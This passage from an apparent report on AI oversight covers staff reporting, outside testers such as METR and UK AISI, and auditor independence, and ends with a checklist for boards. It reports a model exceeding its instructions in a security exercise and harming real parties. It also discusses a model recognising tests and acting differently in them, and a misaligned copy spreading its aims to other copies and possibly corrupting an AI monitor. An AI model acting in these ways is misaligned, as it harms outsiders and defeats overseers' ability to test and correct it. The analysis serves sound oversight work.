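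To look for a political slant, a company could collect every staff request about a politician and have a model grade the answers. This would show where the model failed to write a joke, even if the tester who asked for it told nobody. It wouldn't find a slant on subjects that staff never raised, and staff who think their managers read their prompts may stop asking about subjects such as immigration. Software should therefore remove testers' names before anyone reads the results, and the company should promise not to use the results to assess staff.

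### What outside testers find

Outside testers don't depend on the model's developer for promotion. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in a security exercise. This happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published this even though it had contributed to the problem by deliberately leaving internet access on. Anthropic conceded that its own checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents it discovered itself.

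In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It also worried that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, which would make a clean result weaker evidence. Still, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. As in its review of the staff survey, METR (2026) drew some of its confidence from public use without a major incident. This too is an inference from silence, but members of the public don't work under Anthropic's managers, so they don't face the same social risk in reporting problems.

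### How independent the outsiders are

Outside testers can have reasons to hold back, and METR has been unusually open about its own. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the sabotage report. It didn't, but METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model in scale and training. METR said the missing information wasn't important to its main conclusions.

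The review also changed because Anthropic revised its report after METR sent it a draft of the review in February. METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from its second version. That was appropriate if the revisions dealt with the criticisms, but a reader who saw only the second version would think the original report was better than it was. METR published both versions and recommends the first.

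METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI systems used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report. But each could leave the project without anyone announcing it until it approved the release of its private information, so readers can't be sure that only these four companies started. The companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions.

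METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been reasonable, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a tester who has to keep working with the same colleagues makes similar choices, usually without disclosing them.

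Companies can also control what outsiders see. In a pilot in the spring of 2026, Anthropic analysed samples of customers' conversations for outside partners, including METR. It checked every set of results before sharing, for quality and to protect users' privacy and safety. METR has better access in its investigation of the break-ins. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. An employee who noticed something and didn't report it can therefore tell an outsider without breaking her contract, although her employer may still guess who spoke.

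Six AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but an auditor who hopes to keep the contract also has something to lose by being blunt. Boards can reduce that risk by appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years and having them report directly to independent directors.

### Employees as a safeguard in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 relied partly on staff to notice trouble. One risk it covered was that a misaligned copy of the model might spread its aims to other copies through shared code or internal messages. In a passage METR quotes, Anthropic said these channels were monitored "by automatic monitoring or informally by employees". It also argued that if such a message reached hundreds of copies within days, at least one person would probably see it. METR accepted that argument for use inside the company, but warned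 that a message capable of corrupting one copy might also corrupt an AI monitor.

Neither passage estimates how many employees who saw something strange would report it. That matters fairly little in this case, because if 100 people each saw the message and decided independently, a reporting rate of 5 per cent would still give a 99 per cent chance of at least one report. Staff would also have little reason to be embarrassed, since finding a misaligned model would probably impress their colleagues. A slant that only three people notice and most of the office agrees with is a much harder case, and a company can't assume that staff reports would reveal it.

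Anthropic has tested part of the automatic half of this safeguard. In April 2026 it corrected its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), to make clear that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system. Planted defects would test the human half. Anthropic also let its technical staff read passages it had cut from the public version of the report, and planned to ask reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. More people can therefore spot a misleading cut, but they still have to be willing to tell their employer.

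### A checklist for a board member or auditor

Ask for each item separately for ordinary and awkward defects, because a good average can hide a serious problem.

| Ask for | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| The list of awkward defects the company drew up before testing | Nobody wrote one, or its date is after the release |
| How many testers tried each subject, in which languages | The company can give only a total number of testers |
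| The share of planted defects that testers reported | It planted only ordinary faults |
| Named and anonymous answers to the same question | They differ on politics but not on crashes |
| The share of outsiders' finds that staff had already reported | Staff and outsiders tested different versions |
| Results of standing tests, topic by topic | Managers saw only the overall score |
| Which staff use the company logs, and what it searches for | Nobody has checked the search against known cases |
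| Objections in the testers' own words, with the replies | Only a manager's summary survives |
| The outside testers' contract | The company can veto or edit their findings |
| Staff survey questions and first answers | The company questioned only people whose answers were inconvenient, as METR found at Anthropic |
| Reports to the anonymous channel, and how many staff know it exists | There were none, and the board took that as good news |

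For each awkward defect that nobody reported, the company should estimate the chance that the model has it anyway and show the reporting rate behind the estimate. If the company has never measured that rate and has no other test for the defect, it should write "not tested" in the release file instead of "no issues found".
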